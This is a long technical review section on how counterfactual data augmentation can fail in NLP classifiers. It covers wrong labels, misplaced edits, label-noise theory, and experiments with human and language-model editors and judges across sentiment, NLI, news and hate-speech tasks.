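Word overlap is another shortcut in NLI. A premise often entails a hypothesis that reuses its words, but "The dog chased the cat" does not entail "The cat chased the dog". Joshi and He looked at pairs in which the premise contains more than 90% of the words in the hypothesis. Entailment was more common among these pairs in the counterfactual data than in the original data, perhaps because copying from the premise is an easy way to write a hypothesis that follows from it.

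The evidence that this stronger correlation harmed models is much weaker than it is for negation. On HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap, models scored below 10% on the non-entailment examples with or without counterfactuals, which leaves little room for a difference. On the word-overlap test in the table, counterfactuals improved all three models. The tests differ, so these results don't rule out harm.

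Román Jaimes describes three habits among the crowd workers who wrote SNLI. For contradictions, they used negation. For entailments, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral pairs, they added something plausible that the photo couldn't confirm. The phrase "tall human" occurs with the neutral label 587 times, and so rarely with any other label that the neutral share rounds to 1.00. People who write counterfactual edits face the same three tasks and can easily fall into the same habits.

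Language models leave similar clues to the label when they write hypotheses from scratch. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's human-written hypotheses got 72% of the labels right on SNLI and 88% on data written by GPT-4. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses also did better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that language models use generic words in entailed hypotheses, much like "humans" and "activity" in SNLI. A language model that writes counterfactual hypotheses may therefore bring back the clues that the edits were supposed to remove.

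Editing only the premise, as Román Jaimes did, avoids adding clues to the hypothesis. But the words the language model tends to add can still leave clues in the premise. For example, it added "inside" to a premise about boys on a trampoline to contradict "The boys are outside", and "alone" to a premise about a girl posing for a picture. A classifier given only the premise could show whether such additions predict the label.

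### Harmless posts that mention identity groups

In sexism and hate speech detection, incomplete edits can make a classifier more likely to flag harmless posts that mention the groups it should protect. For example, an editor can make "women are terrible drivers" non-sexist by replacing "women" with "teenagers". The insult then appears under both labels, so it no longer helps the classifier distinguish them, while "women" appears only in the sexist version. The classifier learns to treat the mention of women as the sign of sexism, although the insult also matters to the original label.

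In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen and colleagues followed up their 2021 experiments by testing for this effect. They trained BERT and logistic regression models with and without counterfactuals and tested them on out-of-domain posts that mention gender or identity groups. They also used HateCheck, a suite of test cases that includes many harmless uses of identity terms. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless posts that a classifier flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful posts that it misses.

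| Task and model | Posts, false positives | Posts, false negatives | HateCheck, false positives | HateCheck, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 16 → 37 | 64 → 33 | 32 → 49 | 57 → 41 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 19 → 29 | 71 → 56 | 32 → 60 | 65 → 32 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 36 → 43 | 44 → 24 | 24 → 8 | 35 → 13 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 12 → 31 | 93 → 53 | 45 → 50 | 47 → 28 |

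*Rates in percent, from training on originals only to training with counterfactuals.*

False positives rose in seven of the eight comparisons. On the 1,046 harmless posts in the sexism test, BERT's false positive rates correspond to about 167 flagged posts when trained without counterfactuals and 387 when trained with them.

Macro F1 rose, and false negatives fell in every comparison. Part of the increase in false positives could therefore come from the classifiers flagging posts more readily, but that doesn't seem to explain all of it. On in-domain posts with gendered words, counterfactuals raised the false positive rate of the logistic regression for sexism from 24% to 44%, while its false negative rate stayed at 26%.

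Sen and colleagues tested which edits were responsible by separating those that change the task's core words, such as gendered words for sexism, from more general edits, such as adding a negation. They trained models on data with 20% counterfactuals, either of one kind or a mixture of both. On HateCheck, edits to core words gave BERT the highest false positive rates for both tasks. On the out-of-domain posts, they also gave it the highest rate for hate speech, but the overall ranking was less clear. On in-domain data, the logistic regression for sexism had a false positive rate of 35% with edits to core words, 23% with general edits and 25% with the mixture.

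The one improvement in the table also fits this explanation. BERT's false positive rate for hate speech on HateCheck fell from 24% to 8%, and it no longer flagged some positive statements, such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues note that 55% of the hate speech edits changed words that express feelings, which may have helped BERT distinguish affection for a group from hostility towards it. But the same model flagged more harmless posts in the other test set.

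## Wrong labels and misplaced edits

Incomplete edits can do harm even if every new label is right. Editors also make mistakes, which can weaken a causal feature, leave a spurious one in place, or both.

*Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time* (Plyler, Green and Chi, 2022) uses the review "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific." The label, "positive", describes only the smell. Beers that smell good usually taste good too, so praise for the taste predicts the label without determining it. A correct edit makes the smell bad, leaves the taste alone and changes the label to "negative". The table compares this edit with three kinds of mistake.

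| Edit | Edited copy, labelled "negative" | Link between smell and label | Link between taste and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct edit | This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific. | kept | cancelled |
| Failed flip | This beer smells lovely. It tastes terrific. | cancelled | cancelled |
| Wrong-span edit | This beer smells great. It tastes terrible. | cancelled | kept |
| Side edit | This beer smells awful. It tastes terrible. | kept | kept |

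A *failed flip* rewords the praise but doesn't reverse it, so the smell and taste are the same under both labels. A *wrong-span edit* changes the spurious feature instead of the causal one. Its label is also wrong, because the beer still smells great. A *side edit* has the right label, but it changes the taste along with the smell. The pair then supports the taste shortcut as strongly as the original did, and the edit does no more than an ordinary negative review would.

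If the errors fall at random, their effects on a whole dataset add up. Suppose there is one counterfactual per original and the two labels are equally common. Let a feature's association with the label be how far its match rate exceeds 50%, so that a feature that matches the label 75% of the time has an association of 25 points. The fraction of its association that a feature keeps is then the share of correct edits plus side edits for the causal feature, and the share of wrong-span edits plus side edits for the spurious feature. With 60% correct edits, 10% failed flips, 10% wrong-span edits and 20% side edits, the causal feature keeps 80% of its association and the spurious one keeps 30%.

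### Failed flips and random wrong labels

If a training set has 1,000 originals and 1,000 counterfactuals, and 200 of the flips fail, one label in ten is wrong. For a single word such as "great", the effect is the same as mislabelling a random tenth of the texts. Either way, about 90% of the reviews that praise the smell are still labelled "positive".

A randomly mislabelled review has many similar reviews with correct labels, which outweigh it in training. But a failed flip is almost identical to its original and has the opposite label. Half the labels in these 200 pairs are wrong, and each pair is evidence that praise for the smell doesn't affect the label. With several counterfactuals per original, failed flips could outnumber the correctly labelled text.

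Failed edits matter most if they cluster in one kind of example. If editors usually fail on sarcastic reviews, for example, the labels of those reviews will be split about evenly between positive and negative, and collecting more data in the same way won't change the split.

When an edit fails to reverse a review's sentiment but the label is flipped anyway, a neural network that fits every training label must still distinguish the edited review from the original. The only difference may be that one text has "great" and the other "lovely", so the network may learn that "lovely" means a bad smell. In a randomly mislabelled review, the network could use many other words to fit the wrong label. This is an inference from how the pairs are built, not a measured effect.

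### What theory says about label noise

The simplest model of label noise reverses each label with the same probability *η*, whatever the text. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains why a learner can tolerate this if *η* is below ½. A classifier with a true error rate *R* disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

(1 − *η*)*R* + *η*(1 − *R*) = *η* + (1 − 2*η*)*R*.

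If 10% of labels are wrong, a classifier with 5% errors appears to have 14%, and one with 20% errors appears to have 26%. The better classifier still looks better, so with enough data, choosing the one that best fits the noisy labels gives the right result. But if 40% of labels are wrong, the 15-point gap between their true error rates shrinks to 3 points, and detecting it takes about 25 times as many examples as it would with correct labels.

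With more than two labels, learners can tolerate even more noise if the wrong labels are spread evenly. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove that certain neural networks reach the best possible accuracy as the amount of training data grows if the noise rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of labels. The limit is ½ for reviews labelled positive or negative, and ⅔ for NLI, which has three labels.

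In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Accuracy still exceeded 90%, although the networks needed more data. A random label is right one time in ten, so the correct digit was still the most common label, with about 11 in every 101 compared with about 10 for each wrong digit.

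These guarantees weaken when some texts are more likely than others to have a wrong label. If the noise rate for a text *x* is *η*(*x*), an error on that text adds 1 − 2*η*(*x*) to the expected number of disagreements with the noisy labels. Suppose one classifier is wrong on 5% of texts, all with clean labels, and another is wrong on 8%, all from a group in which 40% of labels are wrong. The errors add 5 points to the first classifier's disagreement rate and 1.6 points to the second's, so the worse classifier has the lower disagreement rate.

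*Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives a counterexample of this kind. It also proves that uneven noise below ½ is harmless if some available classifier makes no errors on the correct labels. These results are for a learner that minimises the number of errors, whereas most training minimises a smoother loss. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) shows that other losses have the same tolerance if they are symmetric, meaning that the losses for the two possible labels always add up to the same number. The usual logistic loss isn't symmetric.

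Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the noisy labels reveal about each input. Let *q*(*x*) be the true probability that the label of *x* is positive, and *q̃*(*x*) the probability in the noisy data. With two labels, the *relative signal strength* is

(*q̃*(*x*) − ½) / (*q*(*x*) − ½),

or zero if this is negative. For a clearly positive review with 10% noise, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If we treat a failed flip and its original as the same text, *q̃*(*x*) is ½ and the signal strength is zero.

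Zhu and colleagues prove that in a task with two labels, if a fraction *ε* of inputs can have no signal, no method trained only on the noisy data can guarantee an excess error below *ε*/2. If a tenth of all reviews were of a kind where flips always fail, this bound would be 5 percentage points. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes the related assumption that the noisy label is informative for every input, not only on average.

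This bound is a worst case because it assumes nothing about how the affected texts relate to others. A real classifier can learn what "great" means from correctly labelled reviews and apply it to the rest. In one photograph dataset where people had mislabelled 40% of the images, Zhu and colleagues estimated that at most 4% had no usable signal. A linear classifier trained on those labels reached 95.7% accuracy, using features from a network pretrained without labels. A deep network trained end to end on noisy labels overfitted them. Fine-tuning BERT falls between these two cases, because it starts from pretrained features but updates them using the noisy labels.

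Diochnos also covers *malicious noise*, in which an adversary can replace both the text and the label of a random fraction *η* of examples. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only on one text, which makes up a fraction *ε* of the data. The adversary replaces every example it can with this text, wrongly labelled. At *η* = *ε*/(1 + *ε*), the text appears equally often under both labels, and the data look the same whichever rule is correct. For *ε* = 5%, corrupting 4.8% of the examples is enough to prevent any learner from guaranteeing an error below 5%, although random noise at the same rate would do little damage. A failed flip works the same way, because it repeats nearly the same text under the opposite label, but an editor doesn't aim every mistake at one text as the adversary does.

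### Editing the wrong sentence

Plyler and colleagues let a program choose what to edit, so their main concern was edits to the wrong span. They worked with *rationale models*, in which a selector picks out a small part of the text, the "rationale", and a classifier predicts the label from that part alone.

Training pushes the selector towards words with high *mutual information* with the label. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If two labels are equally common, the uncertainty about the label is 1 bit. Knowing a feature that matches the label 75% of the time leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so their mutual information is 0.19 bits.

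To make a counterfactual, the program removes the words the selector picked, has a language model write replacements that fit the opposite label, and flips the label. If the selector always picks the smell and the replacements are good, the taste no longer helps predict the label. Picking the taste instead produces a wrong-span edit.

Let *α* be the share of wrong-span edits, and assume that all the others are correct. If the causal feature matches the label with probability *p*₁ in the originals and the spurious feature with probability *p*₂, the probabilities in the combined data are

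*p*₁′ = *α*·½ + (1 − *α*)*p*₁,

*p*₂′ = (1 − *α*)·½ + *αp*₂.

The causal feature keeps a fraction 1 − *α* of its association with the label, and the spurious feature keeps *α*. If each feature initially matches the label with probability 0.75 and *α* is 0.2, the probability falls to 0.70 for the causal feature and 0.55 for the spurious one. Mutual information with the label falls from 0.19 bits to 0.12 for the causal feature and to 0.007 for the spurious one.

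Plyler and colleagues count augmentation as beneficial if the spurious feature loses more mutual information than the causal one. When both features are equally informative, this happens if *α* is below 0.5. When the spurious feature is weaker, the limit is lower. Correct edits can then remove only a little spurious information, while each wrong-span edit costs the causal feature as much as before. The formulas give these limits when the causal feature matches the label 75% of the time:

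| Spurious feature matches the label | Largest *α* at which augmentation helps |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 65% | 18% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 76% |

Plyler and colleagues illustrate the effect with two phrases from real beer reviews. "No lacing", which means that no foam is left on the glass, is a sign of a low appearance score. "Light bodied" describes how the beer feels in the mouth, but it also predicts a low appearance score because mouthfeel and appearance scores are correlated. In a version of the dataset where the scores were less correlated, "light bodied" carried less information about appearance, and fewer errors by the program were enough to stop augmentation from helping.

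The criterion is less suitable for an ordinary classifier that uses the whole text. The gap in information matters for a selector that has to choose between two passages, but for an ordinary classifier the associations that remain matter more. If the spurious feature starts at 85% and *α* is 0.7, the causal feature ends at 57.5% and the spurious one at 74.5%. This counts as an improvement, although the spurious feature is still by far the better predictor. If the spurious feature starts at 65% and *α* is 0.2, the causal feature ends at 70% and the spurious one at 53%. This counts as harm, although little is left of the shortcut.

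### How the analysis compares with the experiments

Plyler and colleagues tested their method on hotel reviews labelled for location and on beer reviews labelled for appearance, smell or palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). They trained a selector on the original data, used it to make counterfactuals, and trained a new selector on the combined set. They also tried a cruder editor that replaced the selected words with dictionary antonyms. The table shows the percentage of selected words that human annotators also marked as relevant.

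| Reviews and label | Originals only | With generated edits | With antonym edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels, location | 26.1 | 39.8 | 12.3 |
| Beer, appearance | 56.3 | 67.8 | 43.3 |
| Beer, smell | 45.4 | 61.8 | 11.7 |
| Beer, palate | 35.0 | 41.2 | 8.6 |
| Beer, appearance (weaker correlations) | 86.9 | 82.8 | 67.7 |
| Beer, smell (weaker correlations) | 79.7 | 86.7 | 9.3 |
| Beer, palate (weaker correlations) | 46.4 | 67.8 | 10.8 |

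*Averages over nine runs for hotels and six for beer.*

Generated edits helped in six of the seven cases. The exception was beer appearance with weaker correlations, and Plyler and colleagues suspect that the spurious features there carried too little information for the edits to help. But the results varied a lot between runs. For beer smell, the standard deviation was 16 points without the edits and 7 with them.

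In a control, the language model rewrote the selected words but kept the label. For beer palate with weaker correlations, this alone raised the score from 46.4 to 66.0, so almost all of the gain came from something other than flipping labels. In the three beer datasets with the original correlations, the control scored below the originals alone, while the label-flipping edits scored well above the originals.

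On the beer-smell data with the original correlations, antonym swaps lowered the classifier's accuracy from 79.5% to 57.7%. The drop looks like the effect of swaps that failed to reverse the review's verdict. Many words that describe a smell, such as "caramel", have no antonym, so swapping the words that do have one may leave the verdict unchanged. Plyler and colleagues expected these edits to reduce the information in the causal feature too.

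The successes are harder to reconcile with the theory. More than half of the words the first selector picked for beer smell, and almost two thirds for palate, were outside the passages people had marked. If those percentages are a fair measure of *α*, augmentation should have done harm unless the spurious features were stronger than the causal ones. But they are only a rough measure, because a word outside the marked passages might have nothing to do with any other aspect of the beer, and editing it would give a failed flip instead of a wrong-span edit.

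Several assumptions behind the formulas are also doubtful. The formulas treat each feature as a single yes-or-no variable and assume that wrong-span edits fall at random across the reviews. But a selector probably makes more mistakes on reviews that describe the smell indirectly, which would concentrate wrong labels in one kind of text. The theory also assumes that generated text resembles real text, but Plyler and colleagues found that their generated text was less varied than the text it replaced. Stock phrases in the edited copies could become new shortcuts. The formulas leave out other errors, such as failed flips. If 20% of edits are wrong-span edits and another 20% are failed flips, a causal feature that starts at 75% falls to 65% instead of 70%.

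### Nonsensical edits and repeated augmentation

In *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Plyler and Chi (2025) acknowledge that the first selectors in the earlier study made too many errors for the theory to predict a benefit. They suggest that some wrong-span edits do less harm than the theory assumed. Suppose the program removes the sentence about taste but inserts one about smell. The review becomes "This beer smells great. It smells terrible." and its label becomes "negative". The text contradicts itself, but it still pairs a bad smell with the negative label and doesn't link a bad taste to that label.

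Let *β* be the probability that the inserted text is about smell, whichever sentence it replaces. In this model, the causal feature keeps a fraction (1 − *α* + *β*)/2 of its association and the spurious feature keeps (1 + *α* − *β*)/2. With *α* = 0.2 and *β* = 1, the fractions are 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier analysis. The benefit depends on a high *β*, which falls if the program sometimes replaces a sentence about smell with one about taste. At *β* = 1 − *α*, the formulas are identical to the earlier ones, so the helpful errors and the additional harmful ones cancel.

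Plyler and Chi use *β* = 1 − *α* to analyse repeated rounds of the procedure. A selector trained on the combined data should make fewer errors than the first one, so its edits should produce better data for the next selector. In each round, the program discards the old counterfactuals and makes new ones from the originals.

Their worked example has a causal feature that matches the label 90% of the time and a spurious one that matches it 85% of the time. The selector compares the two features on 35 examples and picks the one that agrees with the label more often. If the features err independently, it picks the wrong one about 26% of the time on the original data. The table uses a normal approximation to show how the error rate changes from that starting point and from a higher one.

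| Round | Starting error 0.26 | Starting error 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.79 |
| 2 | below 0.001 | 0.96 |
| 3 | below 0.001 | above 0.99 |

The edits soon remove all the spurious information when the error rate starts at the lower value. When it starts at the higher value, they remove the causal information, and the selector ends up choosing the spurious feature almost every time. The threshold is about 0.55 in this example.

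The first selector's error rate is below the threshold here because the causal feature is the more informative one in the original data. If the two features' predictive strengths are swapped, the error rate is about 0.74, above the threshold of about 0.45, and repetition strengthens the shortcut. Plyler and Chi state that they assume the desired signal is the most informative one. This assumption limits the method, since people most need counterfactuals when a shortcut predicts the label better than the causal feature does.

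In experiments, Plyler and Chi swapped whole sentences between reviews instead of generating new text. They took the replacements from reviews that the model had classified correctly with the most confidence, which should raise *β*. They used beer and hotel reviews, as well as headphone and restaurant reviews written by a language model. The table gives the percentage of selected sentences that were relevant, with standard deviations over three runs.

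| Reviews and label | No augmentation | One round | Repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 47.5 (21.3) | 62.9 (23.1) | 66.6 (17.5) |
| Beer, smell | 56.0 (10.8) | 77.8 (11.9) | 93.6 (2.8) |
| Beer, palate | 23.1 (3.9) | 24.7 (5.4) | 37.6 (21.0) |
| Hotels, location | 71.0 (4.1) | 84.7 (2.2) | 88.0 (0.8) |
| Hotels, service | 66.8 (4.3) | 70.0 (5.4) | 74.0 (4.5) |
| Hotels, cleanliness | 55.8 (2.7) | 53.9 (15.7) | 56.0 (17.1) |
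| Headphones, connectivity | 50.3 (8.9) | 57.9 (7.6) | 63.2 (5.2) |
| Restaurants, food | 54.6 (5.0) | 51.5 (11.7) | 57.4 (17.2) |

Repeated rounds gave the highest average in every row, but only beer smell and hotel location had both a large gain and a small spread. For hotel cleanliness, the average barely changed, while the standard deviation rose from 3 to 17 points. The theory predicts a growing spread if some runs start below the threshold and others above it. In one of the three restaurant runs, the selector converged on an aspect other than food, although Plyler and Chi had not specified in advance which aspect it should find.

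Both studies measured whether a model picks out the passages that people consider relevant. Neither tested out-of-domain accuracy, so they don't show how many edits to the wrong span it takes to lower an ordinary classifier's accuracy on new sources.

### Guessing what the writer meant

An editor can also make mistakes by relying on the most likely interpretation of a text. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies this problem for edits that change a spurious feature and keep the label. Its example is a classifier that judges whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends on what the review says about the product, so whether the reviewer likes it should not matter.

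In the example, 90% of reviewers are sincere. They sound positive about products they like and negative about products they dislike. The other 10% are sarcastic. They sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like.

Suppose an editor has to change the reviewer's opinion in a helpful, positive-sounding review. The new version should sound negative if the reviewer is sincere and neutral if the reviewer is sarcastic. An editor who always assumes sincerity will be right 90% of the time but will never write a neutral version. The edits then teach the classifier to treat positive and negative reviews alike, but it can still treat a neutral tone as a sign that a review is unhelpful.

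Mouli and colleagues prove the general point with a simple numerical model. The "text" is a number *X* = *Z* + 2*U*, where *Z* is the spurious feature and equals −1 or 1 with equal probability. *U* is −1, 0 or 1, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If *X* is 1, there are two possible explanations:

- *Z* = −1 and *U* = 1, with probability ⅔. Changing *Z* gives *X* = 3.
- *Z* = 1 and *U* = 0, with probability ⅓. Changing *Z* gives *X* = −1.

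If the editor considers both explanations for every value of *X*, the edits connect all four possible values, −3, −1, 1 and 3. A classifier that is unaffected by these edits must treat all four alike. If the editor considers only the more likely explanation, the edits connect 1 with 3 and −1 with −3. The classifier can then still distinguish positive from negative values, and so use some information about *Z*.

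The proof shows that a classifier trained on such edits can still learn a shortcut, not that it will, and Mouli and colleagues report no experiments. In their setting, a wrong guess leaves a gap in the training data, but the labels are still right. A wrong guess can do more harm when an editor flips labels, because misjudging which passage determines the label produces a wrong-span edit.

Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors several possible contexts for each text, either all the likely ones or a sample drawn according to their probabilities. For the product reviews, some editors would then have to write the version a sarcastic reviewer would have written.

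## How often counterfactuals are wrong, and what the errors cost

The best figures for how often people make these mistakes come from the checks on the 2019 datasets. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised film reviews and discarded about 9% of the NLI data.

The NLI figure looks worse partly because one bad edit was enough to discard all four counterfactuals of an original. The share of edits that were bad was between about 2.3%, if every discarded set had just one, and 9%, if all four were bad every time.

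These rates describe the edits as the workers submitted them. The published datasets contain only the edits that passed the checks, so experiments on those datasets measure the effects of checked edits. The checks tested only whether the new label was right, which should catch failed flips and wrong-span edits but lets side edits through.

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* compared these human edits with rewrites by four style-transfer systems. On Amazon reviews, an SVM trained with the human edits was 5 to 16.4 points more accurate than SVMs trained with the systems' rewrites. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because a style-transfer system can also garble a sentence or change its topic.

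### Who decides whether the label has changed

The measured error rate of counterfactuals written by language models depends heavily on who checks them. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters edit texts from three datasets: news articles on four topics, sentences from film reviews, and SNLI pairs. Each model used two prompting methods. Ninety native English speakers then chose labels for 45 counterfactuals from each combination of model, method and dataset.

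The *flip rate* is the percentage of edits that get a different label from the original. Based on human labels, it averages 75% for news, 58% for sentiment and 100% for NLI across models and methods. With 45 edits per combination, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between the five models could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues also had other models, called judges, label the edits. The table shows the results for one set of counterfactuals, written by Qwen2.5-14B.

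| Who labelled the edits | News | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 58 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, the editor itself | 58 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family | 69 | 98 | 80 |
| Phi4-14B | 71 | 93 | 87 |
| Mistral-Large | 62 | 93 | 82 |
| BERT, trained on the dataset | 27 | 87 | 73 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the dataset | 27 | 87 | 58 |

*Flip rate in percent for the same 45 counterfactuals per dataset.*

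The judges counted between 12 and 32 of the 45 news edits as changing the topic, while people counted 38. For sentiment, however, every judge counted more successful flips than people did.

Edited articles can be hard to label. One original news story reports that the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson struck out 14 batters and ended his team's losing streak. To turn it into business news, a model had him strike out 14 "deals" and moved the losing streak to the stock market, but the article still names two baseball teams and the score. One judge wavered between the two topics before choosing "business". If "sports" is still the right label, the edit failed to change the topic, and the judge would have let a mislabelled example into the training set.

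Across all comparisons, general models from a different family than the editor were closest to human judgments about twice as often as they were furthest from them. The reverse was true of BERT and RoBERTa trained on the dataset. Yet these two were the most accurate on ordinary news articles, with F1 scores of about 95%, compared with about 80% for most of the general models. They may have learned to rely on details such as team names, which an edit can leave in place. A classifier that relies on such details would reject edits that could correct the problem.

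Even the best automatic judges differed from people by about 23 points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that automatic checks aren't enough and people need to be involved.

But the human labels are questionable too. Annotators agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random labelling of the sentiment edits would have produced a flip rate of 50%, not far from the 58% in the study. For NLI, people found no failed flips in 450 edits, although all five annotators agreed on only 58% of ordinary SNLI pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that people followed the inserted keywords. The instructions may also have confused people by describing the task as predicting a model's behaviour from "explanations".

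A flip rate can also miss wrong labels when a task has more than two classes. If an editor tries to turn a sports article into business news and the result reads like world news, the edit counts as a flip, but the label "business" is wrong.

The 2% rejection rate for human-edited reviews in 2019 and the 42% failure rate for sentiment edits in this study measure different things. The 2019 researchers knew the target label when they read each review, while participants in this study saw only the edited text and chose a label for it.

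### The same edits with different labels

Most experiments can't separate the effect of wrong labels from that of other flaws, because they compare editors that write different texts. *Truth or Twist?* comes closer, since its augmentation experiment keeps the texts the same and changes only which judge labels them. The researchers trained BERT on 500 originals and their counterfactuals, with the labels one judge had assigned. They repeated this for each pairing of the seven judges and five editors, and tested every BERT model on ordinary examples.

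| Task and editor | Originals only | Labels from the worst judge | Labels from the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen2.5-32B | 76.6 | 77.4 | 86.6 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2.5-32B | 77.9 | 78.0 | 85.3 |
| NLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.2 | 51.9 | 65.3 |

*BERT's accuracy in percent. For each task, the row shows the editor for which the judges differed most.*

Changing only the labels moved accuracy by up to 13.4 points. With the worst labels for NLI, BERT did worse with counterfactuals than with the 500 originals alone, but it did better with them in 104 of the 105 combinations of editor, judge and task. This comparison favours the counterfactuals because they roughly doubled the size of a very small training set.

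The ranges probably overestimate the harm from wrong labels. Each range runs from the worst to the best of seven results, for the editor with the largest gap. BERT's accuracy can vary a lot between runs when it has so little data, and the results table doesn't show that variation.

The labels in this experiment also differ from those in ordinary counterfactual augmentation, which gives every edit its target label. If a judge decided that an edit had not changed the topic, the edit kept its original label, so failed edits that the judge recognised became harmless paraphrases.

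Wang and colleagues argue that labels from judges who agree with people lead to better models. Their results support this only weakly. Of the judges used with every editor, RoBERTa gave the labels that led to the highest average accuracy on news, although it was among the judges that agreed least with people. The researchers suggest this is because RoBERTa and BERT have similar architectures. It may also be because RoBERTa had already trained on the news dataset, so its labels could pass on what it had learned from many other articles.

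The BERT models were also tested on the counterfactuals that people had labelled. For news, the model trained on originals alone scored 30.7%, slightly above the 25% expected by chance. All 35 models trained with counterfactuals scored lower, between 23.5% and 30.1%. For sentiment, all 35 scored higher than the model trained on originals alone, which got 51.6%, but none scored above 60%. For NLI, the results were mixed. The judges' labels may have trained BERT to classify edited news differently from how people do, but errors in the human labels would also lower these scores.

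### Better and worse machine editors

Comparisons between whole editing systems are closer to the choice a practitioner faces, though they mix several kinds of quality. *MACRO* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of getting a language model to write counterfactuals in seven languages. In the first, the model followed a prompt to find the important words and replace them. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned it on the best of its own edits. In the third, MACRO, they also showed it bad edits, so that it learned to prefer small edits that changed its own prediction.

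The researchers used two datasets with the same texts in every language. SIB200 has sentences on seven topics, such as travel and health. TAXI1500 has Bible verses in six categories, such as "faith", "sin" and "violence". Gemma3-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, wrote the edits. The researchers then trained it to classify texts, with or without the edits in its training data.

| Training data | SIB200 | TAXI1500 |
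|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 92.5 | 76.9 |
| With prompted edits | 91.8 | 75.2 |
| With edits after ordinary fine-tuning | 93.0 | 76.6 |
| With MACRO edits | 93.1 | 77.2 |

*Accuracy in percent on original test texts, averaged over seven languages.*

The prompted edits lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.7 points, or 0.8% and 2.2% in relative terms. MACRO's edits raised accuracy by 0.6 and 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that augmentation helps only if the counterfactuals are good enough.

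These differences come from very few texts. Accuracy in each language moves in steps of about 0.5 points on SIB200 and 0.9 on TAXI1500, which implies test sets of roughly 200 and 110 texts per language. On average, the prompted edits reduced the number of correct answers by one or two per language. They lowered accuracy in nine of the 14 combinations of dataset and language and raised it in one, so the harm was small but fairly consistent. The evidence that MACRO's edits helped is weaker, because they raised accuracy in seven combinations and lowered it in six.

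The study also doesn't show whether wrong labels caused the harm. An edit entered the training data only if Gemma3-12B itself assigned it to the target category, and no person checked the edits. Before training, the model classified 87.8% of the SIB200 test sentences correctly but only 49.0% of the Bible verses. Its classification was therefore weak evidence that an edited verse had the right label, whichever method produced the edit.

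An example from Qwen3-8B, another model in the study, shows what can pass such a check. The original verse tells a servant of the Lord to be gentle and patient. After training with MACRO, the model rewrote the German version to say that the servant should quarrel, be harsh to everyone and be unable to teach. It then classified the result as "faith".

The three methods also differ in how many edits pass, how fluent the edits are and how much they change the text. A prompted edit with the right label may still do little to improve the classifier, for instance because it is clumsy or too close to the original.

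### Word lists and validated edits

Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, measured several kinds of error and their effect on training. In their task, the label is the sentiment towards one aspect of a product. In "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", the label is positive for the battery and negative for the screen. A counterfactual for the battery should change the sentiment towards the battery but not the screen.

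The crudest editor replaced words from a sentiment list with their opposites. It could change the description of a trackpad from "nice and smooth" to "poor and smooth", which contradicts itself. A second editor changed a graph of the sentence's meaning and generated new text from it. A third prompted a language model. The researchers' own system rewrote only the phrase about the chosen aspect, repaired the grammar and rejected edits that failed any of several automatic checks.

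| Source of the edits | Target sentiment flipped | Other aspects unchanged | Contradictory | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | – | 87.2 |
| Word list | 76.4 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 86.8 |
| Meaning graph | 66.5 | 67.4 | 32.8 | 86.9 |
| Prompted model | 84.8 | 64.2 | 14.6 | 87.6 |
| Validated edits | 92.4 | 91.1 | 4.6 | 88.4 |

*All figures in percent. The last column is accuracy on ordinary test examples.*

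The word-list edits lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, and the validated ones raised it by 1.2. Across the four methods, accuracy was higher where the contradiction rate was lower, without exception. The flip rate matched accuracy less closely, since the meaning-graph edits had the most failed flips but did slightly better than the word list. With only four methods and gaps as small as 0.1 points, this order could be due to chance. The two methods that lowered accuracy also produced the least fluent text, scoring about 50 out of 100 for fluency, while the other two scored above 90. We can't tell from this experiment whether wrong labels, contradictions or bad grammar did the harm.

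The error rates are uncertain because they come from a classifier that checked whether the sentiment had flipped. The validated edits had already passed the same kind of check, so their measured error rate is probably too low. The results table also omits how many examples each method added and how much the accuracy varied between runs.

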